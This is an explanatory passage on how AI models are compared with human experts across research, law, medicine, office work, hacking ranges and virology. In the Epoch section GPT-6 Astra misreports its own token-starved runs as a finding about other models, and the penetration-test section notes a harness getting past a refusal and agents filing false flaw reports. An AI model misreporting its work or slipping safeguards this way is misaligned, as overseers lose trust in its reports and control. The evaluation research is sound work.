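*TasteVal*, published in October 2026, uses a ratio of this kind but compares computing time instead of money. It tests what AI researchers call research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Its eight new problems cover areas such as selecting training data and predicting human preferences. The person or model being tested only plans experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the programs and runs them on a single H100, so a poor programmer with good ideas can do well.

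The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline.

| Resource | Experts | Models | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Computing for experiments | 40 H100-hours | 40 H100-hours | Yes |
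| Wall-clock time | 120 hours | 120 hours | Yes |
| Attempts | Best of at least two people | Average of six runs | No, favours people |
| Preparation | A career, plus 4 to 16 paid hours of reading | Training | No |
| Thinking | Whatever a person can do in the time | As many tokens as the time allows | No, favours models |
| Average cost per run | $9,123 | $282 for Claude Opus 5.5 | No |

The compute multiplier is the computing that the expert needs to reach a score, divided by the computing that the model needs to reach it. Two runs rarely end with equal scores, so *TasteVal* uses the lower of the two final scores. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours on the chip, while the model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The compute multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the model finishes with the lower score, that score becomes the target and the multiplier is below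 1. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert would have needed about 7% of the budget, or just under three hours, to match what o1 achieved in 40.

*TasteVal* takes the geometric mean of these ratios over all runs and then over all problems, so a fourfold advantage on one problem and a fourfold disadvantage on another cancel out. Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Fable 5.1 has 1.68, but its interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight problems and results differ enormously between them.

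With equal wall-clock time and equal computing power for experiments, Opus 5.5 does better on average than the best expert for each problem. Its lead over a typical expert would be larger.

The unlimited tokens help the model. It can spend them reading papers, studying old results or predicting what an experiment will show, and every experiment it avoids saves time on the chip. To test how much this matters, *TasteVal* made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. The model began to write down numerical predictions and to state when it would abandon an experiment. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost by 53%, but the interval for the gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no improvement.

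Opus 5.5 was far cheaper than the experts, even with the coding agent's fees included. For the price of one expert run, a developer could buy 32 runs of Opus 5.5 and keep the best result. But those runs would use up to 1,280 hours of chip time instead of 40, so the comparison would match money but no longer match computing power. The developer could instead spend the extra money on more thinking within a single run, though nobody knows how much that would raise the score.

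### Three months or fifteen

*TasteVal* also measures progress by final score alone, regardless of how quickly a model reached it. Scores run from 0 for a deliberately weak solution to 1 for the expert baseline.

| Measure | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, 2023 to December 2025 | 14.0 months | 6.6 to 54 months |
| Compute multiplier, since December 2025 | 3.0 months | 1.7 to 5.0 months |
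| Final score, whole period | 14.6 months | 8.4 to 29.8 months |

The same runs thus show either a sudden acceleration or steady growth at about a fifth of the speed. Both can be correct, because improvements get harder as a project goes on. Suppose the score rises with the fifth root of computing power. Doubling the computing power then raises the score by only 15%, and doubling the score takes 32 times as much. One doubling of the score therefore corresponds to five doublings of the compute multiplier, close to the ratio of 14.6 to 3.0 months.

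That curve can't describe the earlier years, when both measures doubled about every 14 months. A likely reason is that older models were compared with the experts' first few hours, when scores rise quickly, while recent models are compared with their last few hours, when a small improvement takes a long time. If so, the acceleration comes partly from this shift along the curve. The test on final scores wasn't precise enough to rule out that models also began improving faster.

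A company that is short of chips for experiments should care about the compute multiplier, because a researcher with a multiplier of 2 gets the same result in half the time on the same machine. A company that wants the best possible model after a fixed period should look at the final score. Forecasters also have to choose a measure. Putting the three-month trend into the AI Futures Model moves its median forecast for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. *TasteVal* calls this a naive extrapolation, because the problems use one chip and quick, reliable scoring, while leading laboratories run many large experiments in parallel.

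People kept some advantages in method. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. The solutions were not very original on either side. Neither the experts' solutions nor 540 final solutions from models contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the experts' solutions (72%) combined published methods.

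A clear score also helps the models. In a harder version of four problems, *TasteVal* hid the scoring method and removed the data that models could use to check their progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The lower multipliers also compare models without a score to experts who had one. The experts never attempted the harder version, so their results might have fallen just as far.

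## Professional exams and office work

Only 24 experts set *TasteVal*'s human baseline, but tens of thousands of people sit the US bar exam each year. Licensing exams therefore seem to offer an easy way to compare AI with professionals. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in about the top 10% of candidates. The legal researchers who ran the test gave it 298 points out of 400, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for essays. A score of 270 is enough to pass in most states that use this exam.

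### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The examiners don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The figure matches an unofficial chart for the February exam in Illinois. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Eric Martínez points out that most February candidates have already failed the July exam, and that people retaking the exam tend to score lower. In 2024 he calculated where the same score would fall in other groups.

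| Compared with | Overall percentile | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | about 95 | about 69 |
| All July candidates | about 68 | about 86 | about 48 |
| First-time candidates | about 62 | about 79 | about 42 |
| Candidates who passed | 45 to 48 | about 69 | about 15 |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed scores follow a bell curve, took the official average for first-time candidates and inferred the spread from published results. GPT-4 was only about 10 points above that average. He thinks comparisons with lawyers should use the last row, since people who fail don't become lawyers. Among those who passed, GPT-4 was roughly average overall and near the bottom on essays.

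The essay score is also less certain than the multiple-choice score, which Martínez reproduced. The researchers who ran the test marked the essays themselves, at first knowing that GPT-4 had written them. They compared them with sample answers from Maryland instead of using the examiners' marking scheme. If they were too generous by 9 points, GPT-4's essays would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates. They would have to be wrong by more than 28 points for GPT-4 to fail, so the claim that it passed is much safer than the claim about the top 10%. The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

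Martínez also found that GPT-4 did better on the multiple-choice half of the exam when the prompt included preparation material. It got 70.9% of the questions right when the prompt contained little more than the question, and 79.5% when the prompt added sample questions, worked answers and a description of the exam. That moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates on this half. Human candidates also learn the format beforehand, so the longer prompt is probably fairer.

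### What an exam measures in a model

Bar candidates buy past questions because working through them raises their scores. A model that has read past questions and their explanations during training has had the same kind of practice, possibly far more of it. Nobody knows how many questions GPT-4 had read, so its score can't show how well it learns. If it had seen the exact questions, the test would measure only memory. Martínez adds that the exam is closed-book for people, while a model effectively has its training material available during the test.

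Even a fair score may predict less about a model than about a person. A licensing exam covers only a small part of a profession, but it works for people because the abilities the profession requires tend to occur together in them. Someone who can analyse an invented contract dispute can usually also notice that a document is missing from a file and ask the client for it. A model may be able to analyse the dispute without being able to notice the missing document and ask for it.

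Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, cite a study in which GPT-4 averaged 85.1% on four accounting certification exams in 2023, after seeing ten sample questions. They gave nine much newer models 160 tasks from the monthly closing of a company's books. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the marking criteria.

Exams of this kind no longer distinguish between the best models. Benchek and colleagues write that models passed the accounting exams long ago. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) report in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that models had reached the top of the scale on multiple-choice medical tests by 2025. They warn that such tests present all the facts about a patient at once, whereas a doctor has to gather them.

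### Doctors without search or colleagues

Nori and colleagues, who work at Microsoft AI, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test in which the facts come out only on request. A case runs as follows:

1. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient.
2. It asks questions or orders specific tests. A language model with the full case file gives only the facts requested. If the published case doesn't include a test, the model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would be a clue.
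3. The doctor or system commits to one diagnosis.
4. Another model marks the diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published answer. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that treatment would be largely the same.

The cost of a case is $300 per visit plus each test's price at a large US health system. It excludes the AI's computing, which cost about 15 cents a case.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks for errors. The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the US and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists.

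| Who | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels at once | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Visits and tests cost about $14,900 per correct diagnosis for the doctors and $3,000 for the cheaper MAI-DxO (cost divided by accuracy). The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because the AI systems did better on those 56. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorized published answers are unlikely to explain it either.

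Both sides had the same opening facts, available questions and test prices, but the conditions were otherwise unusual for a doctor. Nori and colleagues banned search engines, language models and all other online sources, and the doctors could not consult other doctors. Banning search was reasonable because the cases and their answers are online, but it also removed the treatment guidelines and reference works that doctors use every day and that a model has largely absorbed in training. The researchers could have given doctors an offline medical library without the journal's cases, or used unpublished cases and allowed normal searching.

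The doctors may also have done worse because they worked quickly. They had no time limit per case, but the researchers asked them to finish as many as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. In a hospital, a case this hard could take days.

Tools and time would have to raise the doctors' accuracy fourfold to close the gap, and even the best doctor reached only 41%. Specialisation could instead explain much of the difference. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist and isn't expected to finish the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. The answer depends on who would otherwise treat the patient. In a remote clinic that may be one generalist, who would still have reference books, while a large hospital has a team.

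All 304 patients had conditions unusual or instructive enough to be published in a journal. The test therefore can't measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a disease, and a system that always suggests a rare disease would do better here than in an ordinary doctor's practice.

### GDPval and the cost of checking

OpenAI avoided the problem of missing tools by comparing finished work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, journalists and estate agents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote requests based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. The model received the same request and files. Another professional from the same occupation then compared the two products without labels and chose the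 better one or called a tie. A comparison took more than an hour.

The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes gave its own name. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so some wins and losses depend on the grader's taste.

In the 2025 results, GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the professionals and at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Those ratios assume that someone can use the product unread. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also calculated the time needed when a professional tries the model once, checks the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

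expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

The expected time for a task is *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*, where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time a person spends checking, *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough and *H* is the time a person needs for the task. On the 220 public tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model.

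| Model | Win rate | Speed, unchecked | Speed, one try then repair | Speed, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models, but using it would have slowed professionals down. With these checking times, a model's work must be good enough in about 28% of cases for trying it to save time. The cost ratio for GPT-5 also falls, from 474 to 1.18 with one try or 1.63 with repeated tries.

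The last column assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success. This is too pessimistic if the professional explains what was wrong, as Patwardhan and colleagues note, but too optimistic if the model keeps failing at the same tasks, as models usually did in METR's tests. The formula also leaves out the time people spend reviewing one another's work, which would favour the model if counted, and the harm from serious mistakes that the checker misses. Other experts who reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost rated about 3% of its failures catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

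The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. If ties count as good enough and the other times stay the same, a professional using GPT-5.5 would work about 2.3 times as fast. A model that never failed would make the professional only 3.6 times as fast, because checking would still take 109 minutes. People could then save more time only by checking faster or less often.

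The model's time is also no longer negligible on some tasks. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra's time at roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer.

A win rate of 84.9% also doesn't mean that a model could do 84.9% of anyone's job. The professionals chose tasks that fit into a single request with all the files attached. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the model can't ask questions or respond to feedback. It also reports that models gain an advantage as time passes, because about 5% of the tasks are written as if on a date that is now in the past. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model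 with web access can now look up what happened.

### Twelve accountants

Mercor, a company that sells evaluations and expert-written training data to AI developers, has built several tests of office work. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) reported in January that the best model passed 24.0% of the test's tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law. By September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed a score of 75.5% on a revised version of the test. That is fast progress even if the revision made some difference, but the leaderboard lists only models, so it doesn't show how well a banker or lawyer would do.

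In October 2026 Mercor published a test that did include people. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how the company hired 12 accountants to work through four simplified tasks from APEX-Accounting. In each task, they had to search a company's files at the end of a month, find the right numbers and fill in a table of results. They averaged about 37%, with scores on single tasks ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most attempts took between 30 minutes and 3 hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each of which took less than ten minutes.

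Mercor had planned to measure uplift, or how much better accountants do with AI, but Claude's perfect scores left no room for improvement. Mercor compared costs instead. Each marking criterion met cost $0.21 with Claude and $10.35 with the accountants, about 49 times as much.

That ratio leaves out the cost of checking, as GDPval's unchecked figures do. Suppose an accountant checks Claude's work in 27% of the time the task would take by hand, the share in GDPval. At 37% accuracy, the accountants' $10.35 corresponds to about $3.83 for each criterion they attempted, so checking would cost about $1.03. The total for Claude would be $1.24, making it about eight times cheaper than the accountants instead of 49 times. This estimate assumes the checking is good, but an accountant who overlooks most of the hidden problems in a file may not notice when a model overlooks one.

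The sample is small, with only twelve people and four tasks, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the humans' 37% and the model's 100%, because no human attempt matched the model's. The small number of tasks is a bigger problem, because four exercises can't represent accounting as a whole. Even on these four, the model's 20 perfect attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, if the attempts are independent.

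Mercor calls the participants "junior", although all were licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience. The task writers expected a junior to score about 30% and a mid-level accountant 55%. If they were right, more senior staff would have done better but still scored below Claude. The 42 experts who built the full benchmark had a median of 11 years' experience, and nobody has reported their scores under the same conditions.

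Barton gives several reasons for the accountants' low scores. Mercor originally designed the tasks to make models fail, so they contain many easily missed details, and one overlooked number could ruin a whole table. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company from earlier months. The test didn't cover dealing with clients or deciding what to ask them. Mercor sells tests and training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that both matter, but Barton is open about these limits and says the results don't mean accountants are replaceable.

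The accountants' scores also weaken the earlier argument against exams. All 12 had passed the certification exam, yet they too did badly on simplified versions of these tasks. Part of the drop from GPT-4's 85.1% to Fable 5's 56.4% must therefore come from the difficulty of the tasks, not from exams being especially bad at predicting what models can do.

Opus 5's perfect scores don't show how it would do on the full benchmark either. Benchek and colleagues ran each of their nine models eight times on every task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once, the highest figure of the nine. No model got more than 2.6% completely right all eight times. The higher figure is useful to a firm that can recognise a correct set of accounts, but a firm that plans to file whatever the model produces needs the lower one. Opus 5 wasn't among the nine, and without a run on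 the full tasks we can't tell how much of its 100% came from a better model and how much from easier work.

### Matching the test or the job

The four comparisons differ in the people, their tools and what the testers held equal.

| Comparison | People | Their tools | What was equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, 2023 | Exam candidates | None, closed book | The questions | GPT-4 above most first-time candidates, about average among those who passed |
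| MAI-DxO, 2025 | 21 generalist doctors | No search, references or colleagues | The test: facts on request and prices | AI far ahead |
| GDPval, April 2026 | Professionals with about 14 years' experience | Their own | The request and files; blind judging of the product | GPT-5.5 wins or ties 84.9% |
| Accounting, October 2026 | 12 licensed accountants | Company files, no AI or colleagues | The test, in simplified form | AI far ahead |

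AI's leads were largest on the two tests that deprived professionals of the most tools. The missing tools may not have caused these gaps, because the tasks and models also differed. Still, the pattern makes GDPval the best evidence of the four that AI can match professionals working in their usual way, although only on tasks someone else has already defined. None of the four tests reproduced a whole job, in which people spend months learning how an organisation works and what its clients want.

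Epoch AI has come closer by testing models on its own work, including planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the results by the standard they apply to staff. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that six models, including the two in the title, still fell short of the standard.

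The conditions in this comparison favour people. Epoch AI's designers have long practised the house style, while the models had to learn it from examples. The standard is also a target rather than a measured human baseline, and a new employee's first draft might well miss some of the requirements too. Hong and colleagues also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

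## Tests of hacking and biology skills

A government worried that criminals will misuse a model wants to know the most it could help them do, rather than whether it is better value than a human worker. Testers therefore give the model advantages that an attacker could plausibly have, such as a large token budget, repeated attempts and good tools. They often also switch off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

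A contest can fairly stop everyone after the same number of hours, but in a test of dangerous abilities, stopping early could make a model look harmless when an attacker who paid for a longer run would succeed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) likens tight computing budgets to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. It recommends measuring performance across a wide range of budgets to show what both well-funded groups and people with few resources could achieve.

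The realistic amount of help depends on the attacker. The sample text in *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a small group with about $15,000 and no education beyond an undergraduate science degree. A result that took a million dollars of computing would be little evidence of what that group could do, but it would matter if the attacker were a government.

### A hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models' hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. In December its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one.

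Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find, but nobody planted one in Zero Energy. The models had to take control of the company's research systems without instructions on how to do it.

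| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. One built-in Windows protection was off for technical reasons. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

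Other conditions may have held the models back. They worked without human guidance, and AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human helper could improve the results. The network also lacked real users and the old, forgotten systems that give intruders more to exploit in many companies' networks.

Because of the router mistake, the runs don't show whether the models could have broken in through the outer machines. That would be a reason to rerun a fair contest, but here it only narrows the conclusion. The runs still show that both models can find their own way through a well-secured internal network when nobody is watching. The lack of defenders is a more serious limit, since a security team would have time to notice an attack that lasts 15 hours.

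The result would be worrying even if a human team could do the same, and it isn't a ranking against people. A professional who tests networks by attacking them earns about $60 an hour in the United States, so $168 buys less than three hours of their time.

### How far a larger token budget goes

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 50 million, which AISI had used in many earlier tests, would have stopped at least half of the runs before they succeeded.

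In March 2026 AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests run alongside Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems' hacking skills. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log<sub>2</sub>(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

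A single run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A limit of a few million tokens saves money for a tester who has to run many tasks repeatedly, but it doesn't reflect any real limit on an attacker. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Low token limits distort results most on long tasks. In July 2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

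In the same tests, AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI says the longest task in the set takes people 12 hours. Progress over the previous year also looked about 60% faster with the higher limit, since newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Two testers who ran the same models on the same tasks with different token limits could therefore disagree about both how capable the models are and how quickly they are improving.

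More tokens don't help with everything. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. According to AISI, this is because extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. In the hacking tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the models were also told whether each submission was correct. This is fairly realistic, because an intruder can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

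Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which includes the cost of failed attempts. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success shows an attacker's cheapest way to succeed, but a tester who goes no higher could miss tasks that are possible only with a larger budget.

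### Professionals and agents on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a fair comparison. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for security flaws in the same university network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The agents used the same type of computer as the professionals, and most got the same instructions.

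The researchers also built their own harness, ARTEMIS, which directs a group of agents and checks their findings. They ran two versions of it for 16 hours but counted only the first ten hours. They gave each flaw points for how severe it was and how technically difficult it was to find and exploit.

| Participant | Score | Place out of 15 | Cost of ten hours | Points per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
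| Best professional | 111.4 | 1 | $600 | 19 |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 95.2 | 2 | $590 | 16 |
| Average professional | 61.2 | | $600 | 10 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 7 | $182 | 29 |

The costs for people are calculated at the usual $60 an hour. Based on the $2,000 that participants actually received, the best professional would earn about 6 points per $100 and the average one about 3.

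In their summary, Lin and colleagues report that ARTEMIS placed second and that it cost $18 an hour, but these results come from different versions. The version that placed second cost about as much per hour as a professional. The $18 version scored the most points per dollar but did worse than the average human participant.

Giving both sides equal hours left other differences. ARTEMIS ran almost three agents at once on average, and up to eight, while a person had to investigate one lead at a time. But the winning professional had studied the network from outside before the ten hours began, so it's unclear who would have won with equal preparation. The agents also reported more flaws that didn't exist. Eight of the ten people made no false reports, but 18% of the second-placed agent's reports were false, as were 45% of the cheaper version's. The scoring formula doesn't penalize false reports,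 and the hourly cost excludes the time someone needs to check them.

Differences in interface helped people in one case and ARTEMIS in another. Eight people found a serious flaw through a graphical tool that ARTEMIS couldn't use properly, while both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that people's web browsers wouldn't open.

The study also shows why a test of dangerous abilities needs a good harness. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in a simpler harness, which was the lowest score of all. ARTEMIS had made almost no difference to GPT-5's results on a standard set of short hacking puzzles, so a tester who relied on the puzzles would have had no reason to expect such a large effect on a real network. Safeguards also depended on the harness. Claude Code refused the task, but the Claude models inside ARTEMIS did not.

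As with Zero Energy, nobody was really defending the network. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Professional tests of this kind usually last one to two weeks, and people might have gained more than the agents from the extra time, as they did in RE-Bench. The test included only ten people and used models from 2025, so the exact ranking matters less than the finding that a good harness could already bring agents to the level of strong professionals.

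### Virologists and a question test

A hacking test can include the whole attack, because attacking a simulated network harms nobody. Biology tests can't safely do the equivalent, so many ask questions instead. In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in laboratory experiments. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures practical knowledge that could be misused rather than the ability to make a weapon.

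For the human baseline, the researchers recruited virologists with doctorate-level training and gave each of them questions from the areas they knew best. They expected the virologists to spend about 15 to 30 minutes on each question and let them search the internet, but not consult colleagues or language models. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had received.

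The experts' score looks low partly because the test uses all-or-nothing scoring. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers must select all the true ones and no false ones to get it right. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the expert gets the whole question right only 0.74<sup>5</sup>, or 22%, of the time. Someone who judges 85% of the statements correctly gets 44%, so a doubled score can come from a much smaller difference in knowledge.

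Images don't seem to explain the low human score either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a version with 279 questions and leaves out the 172 that need a picture. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining text questions, almost the same as on the full test.

The comparison was fairer to people than Microsoft's diagnosis test was to doctors, because the virologists answered questions in their own fields and could look things up. In a laboratory they could also have asked a colleague or repeated the experiment, which would probably have raised their scores, though it's hard to say by how much. The result is good evidence that o3 could answer written questions about laboratory problems better than most specialists working alone for a short time.

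### Novices in a real laboratory

Someone assessing the risk also needs to know whether that knowledge helps a person who lacks it. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The difference between the groups' results measures the models' uplift.

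In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. That is about four people against five, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

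The results of the trial and the virology test can both be right, because they compare different things. In the virology test, a virologist has already noticed the problem, described it clearly and listed the possible explanations. In the trial, a novice has to notice and describe the problem alone, and may not realise that anything is wrong. The novice then has to decide whether to trust the model's advice, and carrying it out by hand takes skills that written instructions convey poorly.

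Completing several tasks is also much harder than completing one. If a person has a 57% chance at each of five independent tasks, the chance of finishing all five is only 6%. A model that guaranteed success at one task would raise the chance of finishing all five to about 11%, because most people would still fail at least one of the other four. The control group also had the internet, so even excellent advice from a model would produce little uplift where a search gave advice nearly as good.

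This is a reason to doubt that any model's high score on questions shows how much it would help a novice. But the trial doesn't show that the uplift was zero. With about 76 people in each group and so few finishers, a true doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% would have reached statistical significance less than a third of the time. The interval for a typical task also includes a moderate loss and more than a doubling.

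The trial is even weaker evidence about current models, because it ran in the summer of 2025 with the models of that time. In hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while the later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished. Results in biology may not change as abruptly, since a better model doesn't improve a novice's manual skill. But newer models could be better at asking what the novice has done, noticing a missing detail or spotting a mistake in a photograph, and people may have become better at using them. Only another trial with current models could show whether these changes are enough to improve novices' results. Such trials take months, so their results will often be about models that developers have already replaced.

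### What testers should disclose about people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting tests like the virology one, and its creators consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and other organisations. Under these criteria, a developer that uses a human baseline should describe who the people were, how it recruited them and how it got them to perform at their best, including the time, resources and incentives it gave them.

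Each of these can change the apparent result. An expert score of 22.1% means something different if the experts had half an hour and a search engine than if they had two minutes and no search engine. Incentives matter because people may stop early when more effort earns nothing. Lin and colleagues paid everyone the same $2,000, so another hour of searching earned no more money, although some participants may have cared about their reputation or enjoyed the work.

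The information has to appear in the developer's own report on the model. A report that quotes a human score from an earlier paper but leaves out the conditions doesn't meet the criteria, even though a reader could look up those conditions. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and nothing for the rest. Developers can keep dangerous details out of the public report if they give them to an independent body, such as AISI, that confirms it received them.

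The standard also calls for matching information about the model: the exact version, the active safeguards and the methods the testers used to get the best performance from it. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a low score came from a weak model, a poor harness or a refusal.

If they can, developers should say in advance what a score would mean. In an invented example from the standard, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory problems. A model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert ability, because the test is easier than helping with real work. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger and calls for more testing. The novice trial supports this caution, since o3's lead over virologists would have poorly predicted how much the participants gained.

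The first version of the standard covers sets of test questions and tasks, and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. It also applies only to reporting, so a developer can earn full marks for describing a badly flawed test in enough detail for readers to see the flaws.

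## Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

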